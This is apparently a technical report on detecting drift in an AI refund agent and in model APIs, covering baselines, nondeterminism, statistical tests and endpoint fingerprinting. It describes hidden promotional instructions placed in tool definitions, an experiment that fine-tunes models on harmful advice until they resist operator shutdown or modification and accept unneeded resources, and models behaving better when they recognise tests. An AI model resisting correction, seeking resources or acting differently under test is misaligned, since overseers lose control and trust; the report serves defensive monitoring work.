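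An agent may also treat an approval given under one policy as an approval under the next, as van Dongen and Guardiani note. For example, a manager might approve a refund assuming the customer must return the goods, and the agent might pay it after the shop has dropped that condition. Their company, Restate, sells software that keeps each task on the version it started with, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but the example doesn't depend on their product.

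### Promotional text and the Consensus connector

A tool maker can also use a tool's definition to influence what the agent tells its users. In May 2026, a tool from Consensus, a search service for scientific papers, reportedly had promotional instructions in its definition that users had not been told about. The allegation remains unverified, so it should not count as evidence about the company or about how common such instructions are.

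The connector does show how such wording could reach people who never asked for it. The *Consensus* page in Anthropic's directory of Claude connectors lists six tools, including ones that search for papers and fetch their full text. Tay says that Claude and ChatGPT typically call an academic search server automatically when a user asks a research question. Someone who has connected the service may therefore use it without naming it. They see the reply but may not see the tool definition behind it.

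If a tool definition included an instruction to recommend a paid subscription after each search, the recommendation would look like the model's own advice. An operator who noticed it might check the system prompt and the model's release notes and find no explanation. This would be an attack if the tool maker counted as an adversary. A maker that secretly adds such an instruction to win customers is changing the agent on purpose, and probably against the operator's wishes, so "attack" fits better than "drift event" even if the maker considers it marketing.

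Under its current review checklist, Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that tell Claude to promote products and services. Its *Software Directory Policy* also bans hidden instructions and software that serves advertisements, and provides for initial and continuing reviews. By default, Anthropic scans a new connector automatically and lists it in the directory. Human reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for a closer review.

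The Consensus page nevertheless warns users that Anthropic cannot verify that tools will work as intended "or that they won't change". A connector's listing in the directory is therefore weak evidence about the definition an agent fetches today. The directory provides no evidence about the shop's refund tool, because it doesn't accept connectors that transfer money.

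## Baselines: how much an unchanged agent already varies

An agent's behaviour also varies when none of its components has changed. If the shop sends the same request twice, the agent may grant a refund the first time and ask for a photograph of the damage the second. Before the shop can blame an update or an intruder for a difference, it has to know how much the agent's behaviour would have varied anyway. It therefore needs a baseline, a record of the agent's normal behaviour and how much it varies.

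### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token at random, favouring those the model scores as more likely. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same request should always produce the same text.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending an open Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

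The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds its numbers. The shop's request can therefore get a slightly different calculation depending on how many other customers are using the model at that moment. The calculation for any given batch can be exactly repeatable, so *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls the popular explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, incomplete.

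As with quantization, this rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 questions, so a few different answers change the score a lot. On a larger set of problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the competition disappeared.

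Operators who run their own model can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in a widely used serving program. Customers who use a closed model through an API can get such a mode only if the provider offers it.

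Even then, the rest of the agent would vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors, retries and timeouts among the causes. If the courier's system fails to respond once, the shop's agent may pass a customer to a human colleague instead of refunding them.

### How a small difference grows

One different word early in a task can change everything the agent does afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the resulting variation in 60,000 runs. They gave 500 programming tasks to three open models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times. Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

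In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model had to change a component called Paginator. Its reasoning was the same in both runs for the first 93 tokens. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

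Temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not make success rates steadier. In one harness, it also cut a model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that tests at temperature zero to get more consistent results may be testing a worse agent than the one its customers use.

An agent's results on a single task can be more erratic than its average score suggests. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Such swings partly cancel out over many tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete repeats of a tool-calling test gave standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Grading fixed transcripts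 three times with the same AI judge gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, so much of this small spread may come from the judge.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task, including customer-service tasks in which agents issue refunds. The agents tended to use a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. For example, the shop's agent might look up the purchase and then read the policy in one run, and do the reverse in the next, which leaves its tool counts unchanged. A change in the mix of tools is therefore a better warning sign than a change in their order. The paper also found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved a lot, so the shop can't assume that a newer model will vary less.

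### Probe sets and production records

A probe set is a fixed collection of test inputs that the operator runs repeatedly. The shop might save 300 past requests with their order data and replay them with a refund tool that moves no money. Since the inputs stay the same, changes in what customers ask for can't affect the results.

The set will miss any behaviour that its requests don't exercise, and it becomes less representative as the shop's products and policies change. Its coverage also depends on how much of the agent the shop replays. If the shop uses stored search results, the test won't detect a change in the live index. Testing the model endpoint without the harness covers even less of the agent. *RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh requests as well as the fixed set. But to compare versions on fresh requests, the shop must still be able to run the old version, which may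 be impossible once a provider has moved an alias to a new one.

Production records are the other kind of baseline. They include how often the agent calls each tool, how often it refuses, how many steps it takes, what each conversation costs and how often it passes a customer to a colleague. Rath adds the values sent to each tool, the length of replies and the rate of human corrections. These records cover every real conversation, including kinds nobody thought to test. But they also change when customers' requests change, as after the bad batch of kettles, and they rarely show whether a refund was correct. It helps to compare Mondays with Mondays and to count each type of request separately.

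The baseline period has to be long enough. Rath's simulations use an agent's first 20 interactions, in which the shop's agent would on average give less than one refund. A full day is already much more informative. If conversations are independent, the standard deviation of the daily refund rate is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

The overnight jump from 4% to 9% is more than eleven times as large, so the shop can rule out chance without running any probes, though kettles could still be the cause.

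### Comparing an agent with itself

In the shop's earlier replay, the old and new versions chose different types of outcome for 50 of 1,000 requests, so *RADE*'s statistic D was 0.05. An unchanged agent could produce the same figure. Suppose the agent's choice never varies on 900 of the requests, and it refunds each of the other 100 half the time. Two runs of the same version will then disagree on about 50 requests.

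The shop can find this out with a null test, which compares an unchanged system with itself. It should run the test on both versions. Suppose the new version refunds the 100 borderline requests 90% of the time. The old and new versions still disagree on about 50 requests, just as the old version disagrees with itself, even though the new one grants 40 more refunds. But two runs of the new version disagree on only about 18. For a request that the old version refunds with probability p and the new one with probability q,

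D − (D_old + D_new) / 2 = (p − q)²

where D_old and D_new are each version's disagreement with itself. Averaged over the shop's 1,000 requests, the left side is 0.05 − (0.05 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.016. It would be zero if the two versions behaved alike, apart from chance variation in the test.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice as part of a measuring procedure built around the null test. The experiments, from October 2026, used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained each copy on 6,000 questions with answers and varied the harmful share from none to all. These "doses" show whether the procedure detects a real change.

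One set of 30 questions tested whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task didn't require. Another 30 tested whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Each question was phrased six ways, for 180 probes per set. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classified the replies.

Every version answered every probe twice. On the questions about self-interest, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference exceeded the 95% margin of error in 2 of 40 such comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. The classifier caused only 2–16% of the variability in the main comparisons, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

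The smallest shift the procedure could reliably detect depended on the model. It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. Qwen without reasoning and Llama were less consistent, so the smallest detectable shift rose to roughly 6.5 to 11 points.

In a preliminary run, training on harmful advice alone lowered the share of desired answers about self-interest by about 18 points, but the average over seven traits fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

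The main experiment compared each dose with a copy trained only on correct advice. The figures are changes in the share of desired answers about self-interest, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | no such version |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | no such version |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
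| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At the 75% dose, Qwen seemed unaffected when it reasoned first, but the same weights showed a 30-point drop with reasoning off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, removed about four-fifths of the drift at this dose. One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Kaplan's experiments don't establish why reasoning reduces the drift.

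The reasoning setting therefore belongs in the baseline. If someone at the shop lowers the reasoning effort to get faster replies, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, drift caused by an earlier model update could first appear that day, and the engineers would naturally blame the setting. Testing with reasoning both on and off, as Kaplan recommends, would reveal the drift earlier.

Kaplan also states how large a change each negative result could have missed. At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the drift was at most about 3 points in either direction. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the drop of 4.7 points was within the noise, but the data were also compatible with a drop of 9.2 points, so that result is only weak evidence that the agent didn't drift.

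The procedure will transfer to other agents better than the numbers will. Kaplan caused the drift on purpose and tested only two small open models, in chat rather than as agents with tools. AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, so the method could fail on a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Readings of the unmodified Qwen also differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers, so the smallest figures in the reasoning-on column may reflect differences between servers.

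### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old version of the shop's agent handles 94% of requests correctly and the shop wants to know whether a new version has fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of runs it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

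where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With p₁ = 0.94 and p₂ = 0.90, n is about 720. Rare failures require far more. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

Running 72 requests ten times each measures the agent precisely on those requests but shows little about how it handles others, so the 720 runs are not equivalent to 720 independent ones. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases of one question increased the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three.

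The shop can save runs by giving both versions the same requests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only "flips", the requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails. Flips occur even if nothing has changed, but then they should go in each direction equally often, like tosses of a fair coin.

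Suppose the old version succeeds on 282 of 300 requests (94%) and the new one on 270 (90%). If the shop treats these totals as separate samples, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Now suppose 18 requests newly fail and 6 newly succeed. By chance, 24 changed results would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the paired test gives stronger evidence of a change than comparing the totals does.

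When 8% of requests flip, as here, pairing would cut the number of requests needed per version for 80% power from 720 to about 390. But if the agent's own randomness raised the share of flips to about 15%, pairing would barely reduce that number. The test also can't detect changes that cancel out, so the shop needs D to notice those.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping test items that are unlikely to flip, which let them shrink one benchmark by almost half. This works for their purpose, which is to check whether a model has got worse after being made cheaper to run. A shop that is also watching for attackers should keep some clear-cut requests in its test set, because an attacker may want the agent to approve a refund it has always refused.

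### Checking every day

If the shop checks 20 metrics each day at a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect one false alarm a day on average. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Staff who get false alarms this often will soon ignore them. Testing each metric at 0.25% instead cuts the daily chance of a false alarm to about 5%, or about 18 days a year. Stricter levels reduce false alarms further but make real changes harder to detect.

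Daily tests are also slow to detect a small but lasting shift. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence from many days:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the day's refund rate, m is the baseline rate, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the operator wants to catch. On ordinary days, subtracting the allowance moves S back towards zero. Suppose m is 4% and the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The shop sets k at 0.25 points and raises an alarm when S reaches 2.5 points. A lasting rise to 4.5% adds an average of 0.25 points a day, so the alarm comes after about ten days. Waiting for a single day above 5.5%, three standard deviations over the baseline, would take about 44 days on average.

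If nothing changes and daily rates are independent and normally distributed, this CUSUM raises a false alarm roughly once in 900 days. The method works only if the baseline, m, stays fixed. If the shop recalculates m from the previous week's data, a slow drift will move m too and may never raise an alarm.

### Where benign tuning ends

The shop can base its limits on cost. Letting the refund rate rise by one percentage point allows 20 extra refunds a day, or $900 if the average order is $45. If the shop can't afford that, it needs a tighter limit and enough data to enforce it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing, and keeping metrics separate so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. Setting limits in advance prevents a team from relaxing them to approve an update it already likes.

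The measured change needs a margin of error, which gives a range of plausible values. An authorised change counts as benign tuning only if the whole range lies within the limits. If the whole range lies outside them, behaviour has moved too far. If the range crosses a limit, the shop needs more data. The friendlier prompt, for example, raised the refund rate from 4% to 4.3%. One day's data, compared with a month of earlier records, puts the change between −0.5 and +1.1 points (a 90% interval), which crosses the one-point limit. After a week at the same rate, the range narrows to about 0 to 0.6 points, and the shop can accept the prompt as long as its customers' requests haven't changed.

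Several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. Five updates that each raise the refund rate by 0.9 points would all pass, yet together they would take it from 4% to 8.5%. The shop should compare each update with both the previous version and the last baseline that someone deliberately approved.

*RADE* separates failures that can reasonably be given a price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe ones, such as disclosing personal data. It sets a maximum probability for severe failures, which savings elsewhere cannot offset. A test with no failures is weak evidence that an agent meets such a limit. If the shop's agent reveals no customer's address in 720 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence. At 2,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about eight disclosures daily. For failures this serious, the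 shop should investigate every confirmed case and use ordinary code to block the action wherever it can.

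## Tests that detect a changed model behind an API

A probe set that runs through the whole agent can show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether the model caused the change. The shop can't inspect the provider's weights, but it can send requests straight to the endpoint, the address where the provider serves the model, and compare the answers with ones it saved earlier.

Checking whether an API's answers exactly match those from a local copy of the model doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked hosted versions of two small open models and their own copies of the same models 100 questions, always taking the most probable token. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. The tested models could usually name their family and developer, but gave their size or numerical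 precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

Statisticians would treat the question as a two-sample test. Let P be the distribution of the endpoint's answers when the shop saved its baseline, meaning how often it gave each possible answer to each prompt, and let Q be the distribution today. The test has to choose between

H₀: P = Q and H₁: P ≠ Q

The shop sees only samples from P and Q, so it needs a measure of the distance between the samples and a way to tell how large that distance gets by chance, which a permutation test provides. The test pools the old and new answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups each time. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large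 as the real one. The shop raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, such as 5%.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. They asked each model to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens, and collected about ten answers per extract from each side. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. Call this similarity k. The distance between the two sets of answers, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

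MMD = (average k among old answers) + (average k among new answers) − 2 × (average k between old and new)

Suppose two old answers agree at 30% of positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also agree at 30%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If they agree at only 20%, it is 0.2.

This measure compares each word position separately, so it can miss a change in how words combine. If a model used to answer "refund now" or "wait please" equally often, and now answers "refund please" or "wait now" equally often, the distance is zero because each word is still as common in its position. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because measures that can detect every difference need far more samples.

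With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of quantization and against watermarking, in which a provider hides a statistical pattern in text to recognise it later. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected further training on computer code more than half the time after just 42 steps, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An endpoint test can therefore detect a change that might affect refunds even if its prompts don't mention them.

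In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. No test cost more than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from the original Llama-3 8B about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. In a published example, three of its answers to one prompt named the same publisher and year, while the original model's answers varied, but a lower temperature could produce that pattern with the right weights. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

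### When only some answers come from another model

Cai and colleagues found the test much less reliable. On smaller, quantized models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to its 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' median covers several kinds of change, so it can be high even if the test fails on some of them.

The test did better on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, as long as every answer came from the quantized version. When only 20% did, its power fell to about 5% again. The formula explains why. If a share s of today's answers comes from a different model and the rest from the old one, the distance shrinks with the square of s:

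MMD of the mixture = s² × MMD of a complete replacement

If a different model answers 20% of requests, the distance is only 4% of what a complete replacement would cause. By the same arithmetic, when Anthropic's misrouting fault peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, it would have produced less than 3% of the distance expected from misrouting every request.

The choice of reference also affects what a test can detect. The shop wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since last month, so both of its samples come from the same provider with the same undisclosed settings. Someone checking whether a host serves the advertised model has to compare it with a copy running elsewhere, and honest hosts differ in temperature, default prompts and repetition penalties. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted the alarm threshold so that these differences would rarely trigger a false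 alarm. At that threshold, Model Equality Testing with 200 requests had no power to detect a host that replaced 10% of answers.

One test requires the weights of the advertised model, so nobody outside the provider can use it on a closed model such as Claude. The test uses the model to calculate how surprising each answer is, corrects for the overall effect of temperature, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. On 26 endpoints that its developers considered honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When 10% of answers were replaced, it detected the change in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. But it almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous release when the answers were long.

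### One token in, one token out

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares log probabilities instead of text. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token, so a probability of 0.6 becomes about −0.5. Some APIs return these values at each token position, typically for the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. Comparing them reveals small shifts that might take hundreds of written answers to detect.

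The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the endpoint a single letter, "x", and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this, say, ten times.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Compute the mean absolute difference between the averages and obtain a p-value from a permutation test.

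In symbols, the difference is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens seen.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and three requests in each period:

| Token | First period | Average | Second period | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.61, −0.59, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
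| "Hi" | −1.00, −0.96, −1.04 | −1.00 | −0.83, −0.87, −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.15 |

S is (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into two groups of three. The real division and the same division with the groups swapped give 0.125, and all the others give about 0.07 or less. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high for an alarm at the 5% level. Three requests per period can never give a lower p-value, however large the change. With ten per period there are 184,756 divisions, so a clear change can produce a very small p-value.

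One token is often enough to detect a change because training, quantization and similar modifications usually alter weights throughout the model, and almost any prompt uses many of those weights. The method compares averages because the readings fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, for the same reasons that an unchanged agent's behaviour varies.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They altered the copies by training them further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They summarised accuracy as AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing.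 The first two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The method reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be deleted. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

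### Four months of hourly checks

Because the checks cost so little, Chauvin and colleagues could run them every hour on 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
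| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

The average endpoint therefore changed slightly less than once a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the published weights to stay the same.

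These counts are probably too low. The researchers had no list of real changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before it, and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A small update could fall below that threshold, and so could a gradual change, because each day would look much like the day before. OpenAI's count of zero means the test found no large, sudden change on those 19 endpoints.

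The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The main obstacle to this method is getting access to log probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models, returned them. According to a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and AWS Bedrock did not offer them. A provider can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

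### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, after which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Such near-ties make even an unchanged agent unpredictable, but they are useful here because a tiny change in the model can change which token is more likely.

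For a model choosing between two tokens, A and B, the probability of A is

Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is A's lead over B in the model's internal scores and T is the temperature. In an exact tie, g is 0 and each token has a 50% chance. Suppose an update gives A a lead of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises to only 50.5%, and it would take tens of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, A wins every time. If A had begun with a lead of 1, the same update would make no visible difference at low temperature, because A was already winning.

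Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the changing mix of requests on a server make many near-ties behave like real ones. To find them, the tester sends many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer. Three attempts find 75% of evenly balanced prompts, compared with 50% for two, which justifies the extra requests.

The tester then sends each border input 50 times and records how often each answer appears. Later checks use five border inputs with three requests each. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if an answer appears in one period and never in the other. But with only three requests, an input that splits evenly between two answers will give the same answer every time in one check out of four, even if the model hasn't changed. With five such inputs, about 76% of checks would include at least one false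 alarm.

The experiments therefore measure how much the proportions have changed. For each prompt, the tester adds up the absolute changes in the share of each answer, halves the total, and averages the result over the five prompts. With evenly balanced prompts, this comes to about 0.25 on average if nothing has changed, and 0.5 if every prompt now gets only one answer.

Border-input tracking detected altered copies of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. It reached 0.87 even on models given a single step of further training. Model Equality Testing did better at temperature zero than in its original form, but still cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

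Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints, including some whose models have to reason before they answer. The sample left out expensive models, so the figure may not apply to the model behind the shop's agent. The method could not work on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Claude Opus 5.5 may have the same problem, since developers can't switch off its thinking.

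A separate trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these is confirmed by Together AI's public changelog, where the company announced on 29 January 2026 that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. An operator who read the changelog would have known about this change without any test.

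A border input that is balanced for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be balanced for a different model. After a real change, the shop would probably have to find new border inputs before it could detect the next change.

### Access, cost and sensitivity

The costs below are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | What the endpoint must provide | Yearly cost | AUC on small changes |
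|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Border-input tracking | Text at temperature zero, with the first token visible | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The border-input score comes from a different set of models and changes, so the small gap between it and the score for log probability tracking doesn't show much about which method is better. If an endpoint returns log probabilities, the shop should use them. Otherwise it can try border inputs, and fall back on Model Equality Testing if it finds none. Testing once a day would then cut the cost from $146 to about $6.

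### What a positive result means

These tests respond to any systematic change in the endpoint's output, including harmless ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that regularly sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it reported a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. One change that log probability tracking found at Chutes looks even less important. The probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer.

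A change in instructions or settings can look like a new model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With five such questions and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, they could distinguish 16 current models with high accuracy. They then changed the setup without changing the model. When told to answer in lower case, for example, DeepSeek's Flash model passed as itself in at most 1% of tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected by minor changes and still passed at least 69% of the time. Miao and colleagues state that such a test cannot tell a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other changes in serving.

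An attacker, such as a dishonest reseller, could also trigger the shop's test by adding a hidden instruction to every request. But an openly documented instruction can have the same effect. Mei and colleagues tested an endpoint whose provider discloses that it adds its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Since providers such as Nebius also change their endpoints regularly, a positive result alone is weak evidence of an attack.

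A positive result also doesn't establish a drift event. A test that can detect one step of training will also detect many changes that never affect a refund. The shop has to run its probe set to find out whether the agent's behaviour has moved beyond its limits. The size of the test's reading is a poor guide to this, because the test measures how the model continues "x" or an encyclopedia article.

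Some endpoints change so often that an alarm provides almost no information. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found a new change in nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model at DeepInfra, but none at Moonshot, the company that made the model. An operator should therefore watch an endpoint for a few weeks before relying on its alarms. On a stable endpoint, an alarm is most useful for its date, which the operator can compare with other records to look for the cause.

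### What a negative result leaves open

An endpoint test bypasses most of the agent. When the shop sends "x" directly to the provider, the request contains no system prompt, retrieved documents or tool definitions. The test will still pass if a supplier's page in the index contains an instruction to refund without checking the order. It will also pass if a colleague has rewritten the prompt or a tool maker has changed a unit from dollars to cents.

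The test can also miss changes on the provider's side. A single letter won't trigger a biology or cybersecurity filter, so the provider could make that filter much stricter without affecting the result. A test of the first token won't detect a setting that only makes long answers end sooner. Small changes can take time to detect. When Leshin and colleagues lowered a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, their monitor needed 18 hourly checks to detect the change.

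Faults that affect few requests are hard to catch with occasional checks. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing fault in early August 2025, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have encountered the fault about once every five days. The method would then have averaged that reading with many normal ones. Sticky routing could also have kept the monitor on a healthy server the whole time.

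A negative result also covers only changes made after the shop recorded its baseline answers. If someone had tampered with the model before then, the baseline would already include the altered behaviour, and later tests would not detect the tampering.

A dishonest provider could easily recognise test requests that ask for a single token after the letter "x", and answer them with the genuine model while sending other traffic to a cheaper one. Varying the prompts makes this harder. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. However, customers can't add this protection themselves, because the provider has to install the hardware and publish measurements that outsiders can check.

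## Records and release checks that make a cause traceable

An alarm from a probe set or an endpoint test shows when something changed. To find out what changed, the shop needs to know exactly what it was running before and after that date. It can't reconstruct this later, and providers disclose only some of their changes, so the shop has to keep its own records.

### A version manifest for the refund agent

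A version manifest is a record, attached to each agent run, of the exact version of every component that took part. Here is an invented one for a conversation about a lost parcel, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and time | 48213, 12 November 2026, 09:14 UTC |
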